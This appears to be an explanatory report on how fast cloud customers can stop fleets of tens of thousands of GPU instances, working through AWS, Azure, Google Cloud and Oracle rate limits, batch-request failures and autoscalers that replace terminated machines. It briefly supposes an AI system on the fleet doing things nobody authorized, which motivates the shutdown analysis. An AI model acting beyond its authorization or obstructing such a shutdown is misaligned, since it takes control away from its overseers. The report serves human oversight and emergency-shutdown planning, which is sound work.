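# Stopping Thousands of GPU Instances at Once: Cloud API Limits and the Time Until Hardware Is Idle

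## What a large AI fleet consists of and what it means to terminate it

A cloud provider is a company that owns data centers and rents out the computers in them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models on these rented computers. The chips that do the heavy computation are called accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and others are chips that cloud providers design themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single training run can use more than 100,000 accelerators.

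A customer may need to stop all of such a fleet, for example because an intruder has broken into the machines or an AI system running on them is doing things nobody authorized. The customer cannot cut the power in person because the machines are in someone else's building. Instead, the customer normally stops them by sending requests over the internet to the provider's software, which then has to shut down thousands of separate computers.

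### Instances, hosts and the provider's software

A customer rents instances, each of which looks to the customer like one computer, with an operating system, disks and a network address. An instance runs on a physical server called the host. Many instances are virtual machines, which are managed by a program on the host called a hypervisor. The hypervisor allocates the host's processors and memory to the virtual machines and can halt them from outside. A bare-metal instance is a whole physical server, without the provider's hypervisor between the customer's operating system and the hardware.

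Bare metal is common in large AI clusters, partly for speed. NVIDIA cites the lack of virtualization overhead as the advantage, for AI workloads, of a bare-metal GPU server that Oracle rents out. Oracle also uses liquid-cooled bare-metal instances for its clusters of GB200 chips, which are part of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Bare metal changes how a provider can stop a fleet. The provider can end a virtual machine with software already running beneath it, but a bare-metal instance has no such layer, so the provider has to reach the server some other way.

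Cloud providers group their data centers by location. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has regions, which its *Regions and Zones* defines as separate geographic areas, and each region contains several availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with independent power and networking. The zones in a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart, so that one flood or power failure should not hit two of them.

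The accelerators in a training cluster usually sit much closer together than that, because they exchange data constantly and distance adds delay. Oracle houses its Zettascale10 clusters, announced in October 2025, on campuses within a two-kilometer radius. Stopping a cluster this compact would normally involve only one region.

Software is divided too. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* uses "control plane" for the systems that create, describe, change and delete resources, and "data plane" for whatever does the work, including the running instance itself. Control planes grow complicated because launching even one instance requires them to find a host with free capacity, allocate a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and apply security rules. Termination is also a control-plane operation, and it stops part of the data plane.

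AWS expects control planes to fail more often than data planes because they have more moving parts. AWS's *Static stability* describes how it designs for this by having the data plane keep its existing state and continue working when the control plane is unavailable. AWS also splits some control-plane work by zone. AWS's *Zonal services* explains that Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the service that rents out instances, handles launches through zonal control planes to keep a problem in one zone from spreading to others. These designs help customers who want their machines to stay up, but if the control plane fails when a customer wants to shut machines down, the accelerators keep computing.

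### Stop, power off, deallocate, terminate

Cloud providers offer several ways to switch off a machine. All of them end the computation, but they differ in what survives and in whether the customer keeps the host.

Stopping an instance on AWS shuts it down but keeps its definition and its network disks, which AWS calls EBS volumes. The customer can start it again later, usually on a different host. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, stopping also erases the data on drives inside the old host. If a training run keeps its latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) only on those drives, stopping the instance destroys that checkpoint.

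Terminating an instance is "permanent and irreversible," according to AWS's *Methods for terminating an instance*. By default, AWS then deletes the disk that holds the operating system and preserves any other EBS volumes. AWS offers four termination methods. The default method attempts a graceful shutdown, which gives the operating system time to end its programs. The second skips the graceful shutdown. The third, for instances stuck while shutting down, tries the default method first and uses force if that fails. The fourth skips the graceful shutdown and uses force.

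Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has separate actions for powering off a virtual machine and deallocating it, while "stop" on AWS does both. Powering off a machine ends its work but leaves it allocated on its host, and Microsoft keeps charging for it. Deallocating it releases the host. (The equivalent of AWS's "terminate" on Azure and Google's cloud is "delete".) The commands are easy to confuse. According to Microsoft, the Azure CLI command `az vm stop` only powers the machine off, while the PowerShell command `Stop-AzVM` deallocates it. Either action is enough to end the computation, but a powered-off fleet still holds its hosts, and anyone with the right credentials can start it again on the same hardware.

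Rebooting and hibernating are poor ways to stop a fleet quickly. A rebooted instance typically comes back within a few minutes, and hibernation delays shutdown by first writing the contents of memory to disk.

Billing does not reliably show whether the chips have stopped. AWS stops charging as soon as an instance enters the "stopping" or "shutting-down" state, when by its own description the machine is still preparing to go down, while Azure charges for machines that are already powered off. An accelerator is idle when no customer computation is running on it, regardless of the API state or the invoice.

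### How many machines a frontier fleet contains

Companies announce their clusters in chips, but a stop order goes to instances. The conversion is a division:

instances = accelerators ÷ accelerators per instance

Instances commonly have eight GPUs. Beeler's *OCI Compute BM.GPU.H100.8 Brings 8 NVIDIA H100 GPUs to the Cloud* describes Oracle's BM.GPU.H100.8, a bare-metal server with eight H100 GPUs, two 56-core processors and two terabytes of memory. At eight GPUs per instance, 100,000 GPUs make 12,500 instances.

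NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs through fast links called NVLink, so that they can work almost as one large machine, but the customer still sees separate servers. According to Oracle's *GPU Memory Cluster and Memory Fabric*, one such group has up to 18 hosts, which gives 72 ÷ 18 = 4 GPUs each. This matches the final number in the instance type names BM.GPU.GB200.4 and BM.GPU.GB300.4. At four GPUs per instance, 100,000 GPUs make 25,000 instances, so a stop order has to reach twice as many machines as it would with eight-GPU servers. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA and Oracle still plan an eight-GPU server alongside the 72-GPU racks.

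OpenAI's cluster in Abilene, Texas, is a real example of about this size. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, and runs on Oracle's cloud. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Oracle gave the same figure and specified that these were Blackwell GPUs in Abilene.

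None of these companies gave an instance count, so the number of GPUs per instance has to be inferred from the hardware. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) reports that Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to the site in June 2025. If the whole training cluster uses these racks or their GB300 successors, and Oracle provides them to OpenAI as instances of the kind described in its public documentation, the fleet has at least 25,000 instances in about 1,390 racks. A private arrangement between the two companies could differ from the public product, but the number of physical servers would be the same.

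Project Rainier, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, is larger. Amazon says it has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, with 16 in each server and four servers in an UltraServer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024) describes an UltraServer as 64 chips across four instances, so one server is one instance. At 16 chips per instance, Project Rainier has slightly fewer than 31,250 instances.

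Amazon describes Rainier as having "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but 500,000 chips at 64 per UltraServer is only about 7,800. "Tens of thousands" would be right for servers, and the chip count is probably the safer figure. Amazon also expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year Rainier opened, or more than 62,500 instances at 16 chips each. Rainier is spread over multiple data centers in the United States, so stopping all of it could mean sending orders to more than one region.

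Oracle offers larger clusters, with a target of up to 800,000 GPUs for its first Zettascale10 deployments. That would be 100,000 instances with eight GPUs each, or 200,000 with four.

How long a stop takes is easier to work out for a fleet with round numbers than for any of these. Suppose one customer has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 instances of eight, in one account and one region. This example fleet has about as many GPUs as the announced minimum for the Astra run and half as many machines as the Abilene estimate. Where a provider's limit applies to each instance, the result doubles for the same number of GPUs in the racks with four per instance.

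### From the order to idle hardware

Either the customer or the provider can order such a fleet to stop. The customer's staff or software send requests through the provider's public API (application programming interface), the set of commands the provider accepts from customers over the network. The provider's operators have internal tools for managing the hosts. AWS's *Stop and start Amazon EC2 instances* similarly distinguishes a user-initiated stop from one that AWS performs, for instance on an instance due for retirement. In Abilene, the customer is OpenAI and the provider is Oracle. For Rainier, they are Anthropic and AWS. The provider's route matters if the customer cannot or will not give the order.

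A customer's request passes through five links:

1. The control plane accepts the request.
2. The control plane queues the work.
3. The host receives the command to end the instance.
4. The operating system goes down, by a graceful or a forced shutdown.
5. The provider cleans the hardware for its next user.

Each step has its own limit. The provider caps the rate at which it accepts requests from one customer, and its control plane can process only a limited number at a time. The host has to be reachable. The operating system may take a while to end its programs, or may hang. On EC2, AWS performs a hard shutdown if a stopping instance has not shut down cleanly "within a few minutes". Cleaning also takes time, but it happens after the customer's computation has ended, so it delays the next user without affecting how soon the fleet is idle.

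The time for a full stop runs from the decision to stop the fleet until the last accelerator is idle, which normally happens at the fourth link. It does not include the time spent noticing a problem and arguing about it.

The instances do not pass through the chain one after another. The first can be shutting down while the last is still waiting for the control plane to accept its request. So the total is far less than 12,500 times the delay of one machine, and a rough estimate needs only two quantities:

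total time ≈ N ÷ r + L

Here N is the number of instances, r is the number per second that the slowest step can handle, and L is the time one instance takes to get through the remaining steps. At an invented rate of 50 instances per second and an L of three minutes, the example fleet needs 250 seconds for the first term and 180 for the second, a little over seven minutes in all. With 25,000 instances, the first term doubles to 500 seconds and the second does not change. If one operating system hangs, L grows for that machine, and the total time includes the wait for it to shut down.

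## How API rate limits pace a mass termination

The first delay in stopping a customer's machines comes from the provider's public API. Providers limit how fast each customer can send requests and refuse any that exceed the limit, a practice called throttling. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, throttling helps the service perform well and ensures fair usage for all customers. AWS counts every request toward the limit, whether it comes from a script, a command-line tool or the web console. AWS, Microsoft and Google describe no exception for emergencies in their documentation of these limits, so a customer who needs to stop 12,500 machines at once still has to send the requests within the ordinary limits.

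### The token bucket

AWS and Azure both limit the rate of API requests with a token bucket. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to B tokens, and each request removes one. The provider adds r tokens per second until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the request fails.

AWS gives the example of DescribeHosts, a request for information about hosts, which has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 per second. A customer can send 100 of these requests in one second, then either continue at 20 per second or wait five seconds for the bucket to refill.

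The time for a mass stop follows from the same two numbers. Suppose a customer wants to stop N instances, each instance costs one token, and the bucket is full at the start. After t seconds, the customer has had B tokens from the bucket and another r × t from refills, so the provider has accepted at most B + r × t instances. The last instance goes through at the time T when this number reaches N:

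B + r × T = N

T = (N − B) ÷ r

T is the submission time, from the first request until the provider accepts the last one. If N is no larger than B, the whole order goes through at once. T replaces N ÷ r in the rough estimate of total time, which becomes T + L.

This is the shortest possible time, because it assumes the customer starts with a full bucket and uses each token as it arrives. If the bucket starts empty, T rises to N ÷ r.

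### Amazon EC2

EC2 limits TerminateInstances calls with two token buckets. One counts requests, and it holds 100 tokens and refills at 5 per second. The other counts the instances those requests affect, and it holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 20 per second. AWS calls the second kind of limit resource rate limiting.

If the customer sends a separate request for each instance, the request bucket sets the pace:

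(12,500 − 100) ÷ 5 = 2,480 seconds, or a little over 41 minutes

A single request can name up to 1,000 instances, however, so the example fleet needs as few as 13 requests. The request bucket holds enough tokens for all of them, and the instance bucket becomes the binding limit:

(12,500 − 1,000) ÷ 20 = 575 seconds, or 9 minutes 35 seconds

Groups of five instances are enough, and larger groups save no time. At five per request, the fleet takes 2,500 requests, and the request bucket lets those through in 480 seconds, which is already less than 575.

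Five minutes into the order, AWS has accepted termination requests for 7,000 of the 12,500 instances. The other 5,500, with 44,000 GPUs, have received no command. The customer can choose the first 1,000 instances, so it makes sense to start with those that an intruder has entered or that are running the suspect AI system.

A fleet of 25,000 instances takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. This is slightly more than twice as long as a fleet half that size takes, because the initial burst is 1,000 for both.

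AWS does not explain what happens when a request names more instances than the bucket has tokens. In *ec2 throttling and batch operations*, a post on AWS's re:Post forum, a customer asked whether one request for 1,000 instances would empty the bucket and force a one-minute wait. By AWS's numbers, an empty bucket refills in 50 seconds. If AWS refuses oversized requests, the customer can still request termination of 1,000 instances every 50 seconds and of the last 500 after another 25 seconds, which again takes 575 seconds in total.

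Waiting a full minute each time would extend the order to 12 minutes. The bucket would be full for the last ten seconds of each wait, and AWS would discard 200 tokens. Sending one request for 20 instances every second after the initial burst avoids this waste by using tokens as they arrive.

RunInstances, the action that launches instances, also has an instance bucket of 1,000 tokens, but it refills at only 2 per second. Launching the example fleet would take 5,750 seconds, or about 96 minutes, ten times as long as terminating it. AWS sets the same limit for restarting stopped instances. The difference helps a customer shutting down a fleet, because an intruder or a faulty program in the same account cannot launch replacements as fast as the customer can terminate them. However, after a false alarm, the customer needs at least an hour and a half to bring the machines back.

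### Azure

Azure applies limits at two points. A request first reaches Azure Resource Manager, which Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* describes as "the front door to Azure." Resource Manager checks who is sending the request and applies its own limits, then passes the request to Azure Compute, which manages virtual machines and has separate limits.

Compute is the slower of the two for a mass stop. According to Microsoft's *Compute throttling limits*, deletions and deallocations share a bucket of 1,500 requests that refills at 500 per minute. Each subscription, which is Azure's unit for managing and billing resources, has one such bucket per region. If the customer sends one request per virtual machine, the example fleet takes:

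(12,500 − 1,500) ÷ 500 = 22 minutes

Azure adds the tokens once a minute instead of continuously, so Compute can accept 1,500 requests at the start and 500 more at each of the next 22 refills.

Azure Resource Manager, which receives requests before Compute does, limits each sender separately. According to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, each service principal, the identity under which an application signs in, has a bucket of 200 deletions that refills at 10 per second. Writes have a separate bucket of the same size. One service principal can therefore delete the example fleet in (12,500 − 200) ÷ 10 = 1,230 seconds, or 20.5 minutes. Compute needs 22 minutes, so it remains the binding limit.

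Because the margin is small, a customer who divides the fleet between two regions to speed things up gets two Compute buckets but may still need about 20 minutes to send all the requests through a single service principal. Adding service principals removes this obstacle. Microsoft sets the limit for a whole subscription at 15 times the limit for one service principal, which allows a burst of 3,000 requests and then 150 per second.

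Microsoft began moving subscriptions to Azure Resource Manager's present, higher limits in 2024. Under the old limits, a service principal could send 15,000 deletions but only 1,200 writes an hour to each running copy of Resource Manager, and a region has several copies. Microsoft says the new limits are 2.4 times higher for deletions and 30 times higher for writes.

Powering off a single virtual machine draws on a different Compute bucket from deleting or deallocating it. The bucket has the same size and refill, so powering off the whole fleet also takes 22 minutes. But a customer can use both buckets at once, by deallocating half the machines and powering off the other half:

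(6,250 − 1,500) ÷ 500 = 9.5, so the order is complete at the tenth refill, after 10 minutes

Two service principals would have to share the work if Resource Manager counts both commands as writes. The powered-off half of the fleet would stay on its hosts. The method does not work for individual machines in a scale set (a group of virtual machines that Azure manages together), because all three commands share one bucket there.

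EC2 customers can similarly divide a fleet between stopping and terminating, because each action has its own instance bucket of 1,000 tokens that refills at 20 per second. A customer who stops 6,250 instances and terminates the other 6,250 needs 262.5 seconds, or less than four and a half minutes. This follows from the published limits, but neither AWS nor Microsoft describes dividing a fleet this way as a method for stopping it.

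### Google Cloud

Google Cloud limits the number of requests per minute and also the number of operations that can be unfinished at the same time.

*Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits* describes a Google Cloud request quota that resets at fixed times rather than refilling gradually. A project (Google's counterpart to an account) that uses up its quota at 10:00:15 has to wait until the next interval begins, for instance at 10:01:00. Each region has its own quota.

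Google Cloud does not publish a default for the quota that covers deleting instances, though customers can look up their own in the console. With a hypothetical quota of 1,500 requests per minute that resets at the start of each minute, deleting 12,500 instances at one per request takes nine quota intervals. If the customer starts at 10:00:15, the last requests go out at 10:08:00, 7 minutes 45 seconds later. If the customer starts at 10:00:58 and can send requests fast enough, 3,000 go through within a few seconds because the quota resets two seconds after the start, but the last requests still go out at 10:08:00.

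The other limit is on in-flight operations, which Google has accepted but not finished. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas*, the default cap for most types of operation, including stopping an instance, is 500 per project and region. Once 500 stop operations are in progress, Google refuses further ones until some finish.

The cap leads to a different formula. Think of it as 500 places, each of which one operation occupies from acceptance to completion. If an operation takes D seconds, each place handles one operation every D seconds, and C places together handle C ÷ D operations per second:

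throughput = cap ÷ duration

Queueing theory has a general version of this relation, called Little's law.

If each stop takes 90 seconds, about 5.6 instances stop per second (500 ÷ 90). The example fleet then takes 12,500 × 90 ÷ 500 = 2,250 seconds, or 37.5 minutes, the same as stopping 25 groups of 500 one after another. Google would accept the last request after 36 minutes. Unlike the submission times for EC2 and Azure, the 37.5 minutes includes the last group's shutdown.

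The 90 seconds per stop is an assumption, and the total time is proportional to it. Stopping the whole fleet takes 12.5 minutes if each stop takes 30 seconds, and more than two hours if each takes five minutes.

Slow shutdowns therefore cause more delay under Google's cap than under a token bucket. On EC2, an instance that hangs while shutting down delays only itself, because AWS has already accepted its request and keeps refilling the bucket. On Google Cloud, the hung instance also occupies one of the cap's 500 places. If 50 instances hang at once, the rest of the fleet stops 10 percent more slowly. This gives a customer in a hurry a reason to skip the graceful shutdown for the whole fleet, not just for the machines that hang.

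The 37.5 minutes apply to stopping instances, not deleting them. Google lists deletion as having a different default limit but does not give the number, so the time to delete the fleet cannot be calculated from the published limits. Using both commands might be faster, since each type of operation has its own cap, but Google also caps the total operations in progress in a region.

Google returns the same error, code 403 with the reason `rateLimitExceeded`, when a customer exceeds either the request quota or the in-flight cap. A customer who has used up the request quota should wait for the next minute, while one who has hit the in-flight cap has to wait for earlier stops to finish. Software for stopping a fleet should read the full API response, because only the details there identify the in-flight cap, and Google leaves them out of the log that customers see in its Logs Explorer.

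### Oracle and the published limits compared

Oracle's limits matter here because its cloud runs the OpenAI cluster in Abilene. Oracle (2025) confirms that it throttles many API requests and refuses those that come too quickly, but gives no rate for its compute service. Oracle's *API Rate Limits* does list limits for the service that manages users and their sign-ins, which range from 10 to 95 authentication requests per second depending on the type of account. A customer cannot work out from these limits how fast Oracle accepts requests to terminate instances.

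In its *Public Cloud API Rate Limits*, OVHcloud, a smaller provider, gives a more specific limit of 20 compute API requests per second for each project. At one instance per request, sending the termination requests for the example fleet would take 625 seconds.

The table compares the default limits for a fleet in one account and one region. The last column covers the same 100,000 GPUs at four per instance, as in the GB200 racks.

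| Provider and command | Default limit | 12,500 instances | 25,000 instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, terminate, several instances per request | 1,000 instances, then 20 per second | 9 min 35 s | 20 min |
| AWS, terminate, one instance per request | 100 requests, then 5 per second | 41 min 20 s | 83 min |
| Microsoft, delete or deallocate, one machine per request | 1,500 requests, then 500 per minute | 22 min | 47 min |
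| Google Cloud, stop, assuming 90 seconds each | 500 operations in flight | 37.5 min, including shutdown | 75 min, including shutdown |
| OVHcloud, one instance per request | 20 requests per second | 10 min 25 s | 20 min 50 s |
| Oracle | No published rate for compute | Unknown | Unknown |

The longest time for EC2 is more than four times the shortest, and the only difference is how the customer's script groups the instances. A test on a small fleet may not reveal the delay, because with 100 instances or fewer, even a script that sends one request per instance never exhausts the request bucket.

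### Spreading the fleet and raising the limits

All these times assume that the fleet sits in one account and one region. AWS counts requests separately for each account and region, Azure for each subscription and region, and Google for each project and region. If a customer divides the fleet equally among k such units and sends the orders in parallel, the submission time becomes:

T = (N ÷ k − B) ÷ r

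With two accounts on EC2, each must terminate 6,250 instances, which takes 262.5 seconds. With four, it takes 106 seconds. With 13, each account has fewer than 1,000 instances, so the initial burst covers the whole fleet. If the instances are divided unevenly, the account with the most determines the time.

A training cluster usually sits in one region, but several accounts can rent machines there. Creating more users within one account does not raise the request limit. AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* states that users' requests are attributed to the underlying account and that the maximum rate may vary across regions. Dividing the fleet among accounts also complicates an emergency shutdown, because the customer needs working credentials for every account. If the fleet is split evenly across thirteen accounts, one missing password can leave a thirteenth of it running.

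Project Rainier's roughly 31,250 instances would take about 25 minutes to terminate from a single account in a single region at the default limits. If Anthropic divides them equally among five accounts, the time falls to about four and a half minutes.

A customer can also ask for higher limits. AWS advises asking for at most three times the existing limit "in a single request", which suggests that a customer can ask again later and go beyond three times the default. AWS also advises raising the refill rate before the capacity of the bucket. The refill rate matters more for a large fleet. By the formula, tripling only the capacity of EC2's instance bucket cuts the example fleet's time from 575 seconds to 475. Tripling only the refill rate cuts it to 192 seconds, and tripling both cuts it to 158.

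TerminateInstances has both a request limit and a resource limit, and AWS asks customers to specify which one they want to raise. Raising the request limit doesn't help a customer who already terminates many instances per request.

API throttling can also be confused with other limits. AWS distinguishes it from service quotas, which among other things keep customers from accidentally creating more resources than they need. A customer may get permission to run 12,500 instances and still have the default throttling limits for terminating them.

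Customers have to request higher limits in advance. On AWS, they do this through a support case, and even at the default limits, AWS would accept termination requests for the whole example fleet in under ten minutes, perhaps before anyone there had read the case. On the request form, AWS also asks for a one-hour window when throttling or usage peaked. A customer preparing for an event that has never happened will not have such a window unless a drill has produced one.

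Google lets customers request higher quotas through its console, but it also has system limits, which it does not raise. One caps the total requests to a region per minute, including reads and writes. Microsoft's documentation of its Compute limits includes no procedure for raising them. Companies that rent 100,000 GPUs probably negotiate their limits directly with the provider, so the actual limits for OpenAI or Anthropic could be well above the defaults.

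### Retries and status checks

Software that sends a mass stop must handle refused requests. AWS, Azure and Oracle all recommend or support waiting before a retry. AWS recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. It also advises capping the wait and the number of retries, and randomizing the waits so that many programs do not retry at the same moment. Oracle suggests waits that grow from a few seconds to at most 60 seconds.

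Backoff works well for occasional errors, but a mass stop can fail if the software gives up too early. Suppose a script sends 12,500 requests to EC2 at once, one for each instance. It retries each refused request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds and then gives up. The final attempt comes 31 seconds after the first. The request bucket has supplied at most 100 + 5 × 31 = 255 tokens by then, so more than 12,200 instances are still running when the script ends.

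A better script sends the initial burst and then keeps to the refill rate, so the API seldom refuses its requests. It should also keep retrying, with no limit, until every instance has gone through. On Azure, each refusal includes a Retry-After value, which the script can use to set its wait in seconds. If the script retries sooner, Azure does not process the request and returns a new waiting time.

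Retries also use up the allowance. On EC2, each request removes a token, so a retry after a server error removes another. Azure also limits each virtual machine to 12 deletions or deallocations, and then 4 per minute. A normal stop needs one request per machine and never reaches this limit, but a script that keeps repeating the command for a stuck machine can.

The customer also has to find out which machines have stopped. On EC2, requests for information draw on a separate bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 per second, so status checks do not slow the termination. However, checking 12,500 instances one by one takes 620 seconds, which is longer than the 575 seconds it takes to terminate them.

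Checking many instances in one request is faster, but AWS gives requests such as DescribeInstances a smaller bucket, of 50 tokens refilled at 10 per second, when the customer neither filters the results nor divides them into pages. AWS suggests waiting a few minutes before the first check. Customers can also avoid repeated checks by using EventBridge, an AWS service that notifies them when an instance changes state.

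Azure Compute allows 15,000 requests for checking on operations, refilled at 5,000 per minute, which is enough to check the whole example fleet at once. But requests first pass through Azure Resource Manager, which allows each service principal only 250 reads and then 25 per second, so one round of individual checks takes about eight minutes.

On Google Cloud, status checks can interfere with the stop order because reads and writes both count toward a fixed limit on all requests to a region. AWS has a similar arrangement in Auto Scaling, its service for managing groups of instances. AWS warns in *My application is getting “Rate Exceeded” errors* that excessive "describe" calls count toward the allowed rate.

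Other software in the account may already be using the API request allowance when the emergency begins. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can use an autoscaler to add and remove machines as demand changes. The autoscaler can send enough requests to exceed the subscription's limit, according to Microsoft's *429 too many requests errors*. An intruder with stolen credentials also uses the customer's allowance.

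On Azure, powering off a virtual machine shares a bucket with starting, restarting and updating machines, which management software does all the time. Deleting and deallocating share theirs only with simulated evictions, a kind of test, so that bucket is more likely to be full when the customer needs it. Starting with an empty bucket raises the time for the example fleet only from 22 minutes to 25 on Azure and from 575 seconds to 625 on EC2, provided that other software stops sending requests. If that software continues, it takes a share of every refill, and the customer may have to revoke the software's credentials first.

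### Whether the limits bind the provider's operators

AWS, Microsoft and Google do not say in their documentation of these limits whether the limits apply to their own operators' internal tools. AWS names third-party applications, command-line tools and its console as sources of the requests it throttles, but not its own operators.

The rate limits probably do not apply in the same way to a cloud provider's own operators. Each limit applies to a customer's account, partly to keep that customer from crowding out others, and that reason does not apply to the provider's staff. But operators may face other limits inside the provider's systems, and none of the three companies gives a rate at which its operators can stop instances.

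## Batch calls, group deletion and software that replaces machines

A customer can send fewer requests by listing many machines in each one or by deleting the group that contains them. However, one invalid entry can make the whole request fail, and the software that manages a group may launch new machines to replace the terminated ones.

### How batch requests fail

AWS's *terminate-instances* recommends EC2 batches smaller than the maximum of 1,000 instance IDs but doesn't give a size. Smaller batches limit the effect of an incorrect ID, because EC2 terminates none of the instances in a request if a single ID is wrong. One mistake in a list of 1,000 can therefore leave the other 999 machines running.

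A script that works from a saved list of instance IDs is likely to make mistakes. Large fleets lose and replace machines regularly, so yesterday's list may contain IDs that no longer exist. Terminated instances remain visible for only about an hour, and EC2 probably treats an ID that has disappeared as incorrect.

Terminating an EC2 instance twice has the same effect as terminating it once, so a batch can include instances that are already shutting down. A script can also safely resend a batch if the connection drops before EC2 responds.

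Termination protection causes a different kind of failure. This is a setting that makes EC2 refuse to terminate an instance through the API, and customers use it to prevent accidents. AWS's *TerminateInstances* gives an example of one request that lists four instances in two availability zones:

| Instance | Zone | Protected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | us-east-1a | No | Terminated |
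| B | us-east-1a | No | Terminated |
| C | us-east-1b | Yes | Still running |
| D | us-east-1b | No | Still running |

Instance D has no protection, but it keeps running because the request also includes C, which is protected and in the same zone. EC2 reports that the request failed even though it is terminating A and B. If the script sends the same list again, C and D still won't terminate. The customer has to take C off the list or turn off its protection before D will terminate.

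Most instances in a training cluster are probably in one zone, so one protected instance would block its entire batch.

The size of the batches makes a large difference even when bad entries are rare. Suppose one instance in 1,000 is protected, at random, and the whole fleet is in one zone. The chance that a batch of b instances contains no protected instance is:

0.999^b

This is 37 percent for a batch of 1,000 and 98 percent for a batch of 20. On the first pass through the example fleet, batches of 1,000 would leave about 7,800 of the 12,500 instances running on average, while batches of 20 would leave about 250.

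Batches of 20 also add no time. They take 625 requests, which EC2's request limit allows in 105 seconds, far less than the 575 seconds its limit on instances already requires.

Customers can check in advance whether they have the necessary permissions by sending a termination request with the "dry run" option, which doesn't terminate anything. AWS describes this option only as a permissions check, so it may not reveal which instances are protected from termination.

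Tencent Cloud handles errors differently in an API for physical machines in its edge zones, which are sites close to users. According to Tencent Cloud's *TerminateInstances*, a request can list up to 100 machines. The API terminates the ones it can and returns separate lists of successes and failures, with an error code for each failure, so a script can retry only the failures. In Tencent's example, one of two machines cannot be terminated because it is still being set up, but the API terminates the other.

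The Tencent API accepts 20 requests per second, so a customer could list 12,500 machines in 125 requests, which would take a little over six seconds. Tencent Cloud does not state how fast its software then processes them.

Rejecting a whole list over one wrong ID makes sense in everyday use, because termination is irreversible and a wrong ID may mean that someone supplied the wrong list. In an emergency, partial success is more useful, since every machine that stops reduces the harm.

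### Batches in an Auto Scaling group

In EC2 Auto Scaling, each group of instances has a desired capacity, the number of instances it should contain. The service's own termination command can lower this number when it terminates an instance.

On August 17, 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling now supports batch instance termination* (2026) announced that this command could take up to 100 instance IDs per call. AWS lists AI training jobs among the intended uses. For the example fleet, this cuts the number of calls from 12,500 to 125.

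AWS checks all the instances in a batch before it terminates any of them, so one invalid entry in a batch of 100 presumably blocks the other 99. It still applies lifecycle hooks, which pause the termination of an instance so that the customer's software can do something first, such as save logs. It also still gives load balancers, which distribute network traffic among machines, time to finish open connections. A batch that AWS accepts in a second can therefore take much longer to shut down.

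AWS may refuse a *TerminateInstanceInAutoScalingGroup* call because other scaling activities are in progress in the group or because an earlier update is still pending. Either error could interrupt a mass stop. AWS does not specify whether one batch can block the next, so a script that sends 125 batches to one group should be able to retry. The command also doesn't work on instances in a warm pool, a reserve that the customer has prepared in advance, so the customer has to handle those separately.

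A customer can instead detach instances from the group and then terminate them directly through EC2. AWS's *DetachInstances* limits each call to 20 instances, so detaching the example fleet takes 625 calls before the first termination request.

### Whether deleting a group avoids the limits

Microsoft's *Virtual Machine Scale Sets* lists one operation that deletes a whole Azure scale set and others that delete or deallocate particular machines in it.

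Requests to delete whole sets draw on a different bucket from requests to delete individual machines. According to Microsoft, the bucket for whole sets holds 525 requests and refills at 175 per minute. If the example fleet is in 13 sets of up to 1,000 machines each, the customer can delete the whole fleet with 13 requests. If the customer deletes the machines individually, submitting the requests alone takes 22 minutes.

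Azure may still count the machines inside a scale set, however. Microsoft warns that a batch request, such as one that resizes a scale set, can count more than once against a limit. Its sample response to a scale-set deletion shows four remaining allowances. Two are for deleting scale sets, and the others are `VMScaleSetBatchedVMRequests`, with 3,704 left, and `VmssQueuedVMOperations`, with 4,720 left. These names suggest that Azure also limits the work on individual machines. If each machine uses one count, 3,704 would cover less than a third of the example fleet.

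The sample may be out of date, since an error message on the same page is from June 2018 and Microsoft's list of Compute limits contains neither name. Deleting a scale set therefore avoids the published limit on individual deletions but may run into another that Microsoft does not publish. Customers can test this by deleting a test set of ten machines and checking the `x-ms-request-charge` response header, which shows whether the request used one count or ten.

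Customers can also shrink a scale set to zero, but some machines may remain. Microsoft's *Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets now provide simpler management during scale-in* announced instance protection, which lets customers exempt chosen machines when a set shrinks. Customers should check for protected machines afterwards.

Azure customers can also use one request to delete a resource group, which is a container for related resources such as machines, disks and networks. Azure Resource Manager probably sends Azure Compute a separate deletion request for each machine or scale set in the group, in which case the Compute limits still apply. Deleting the group also deletes its disks, including any that hold checkpoints, so it is a poor choice if the customer wants to resume training or investigate an intrusion.

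Google Cloud's equivalent is a managed instance group, which a customer can resize to zero or delete. It is unclear whether Google counts either action as one operation or as one per machine toward its cap on in-flight operations. If it counts each machine, using the group reduces the number of requests but not the time needed to stop the machines.

Kubernetes calls each machine in a cluster a node, and cloud providers let customers manage similar nodes together in a node pool. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google Cloud's managed version of Kubernetes. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters*, GKE does not support its usual autoscaler in clusters of 15,000 to 65,000 nodes, and customers resize node pools through the GKE API. A fleet of 25,000 four-GPU instances falls in this range, but the example fleet of 12,500 instances does not. In either case,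 the nodes are ordinary Google Cloud instances, and Google's compute service still has to remove each one.

### Why autoscalers replace terminated machines

Software that manages a group of machines repeatedly compares the number that are working with the desired number, and launches more if there are too few. This keeps a service running when hardware fails, but the software also replaces machines that the customer has terminated. AWS confirms that an Auto Scaling group does this unless the customer lowers the desired capacity.

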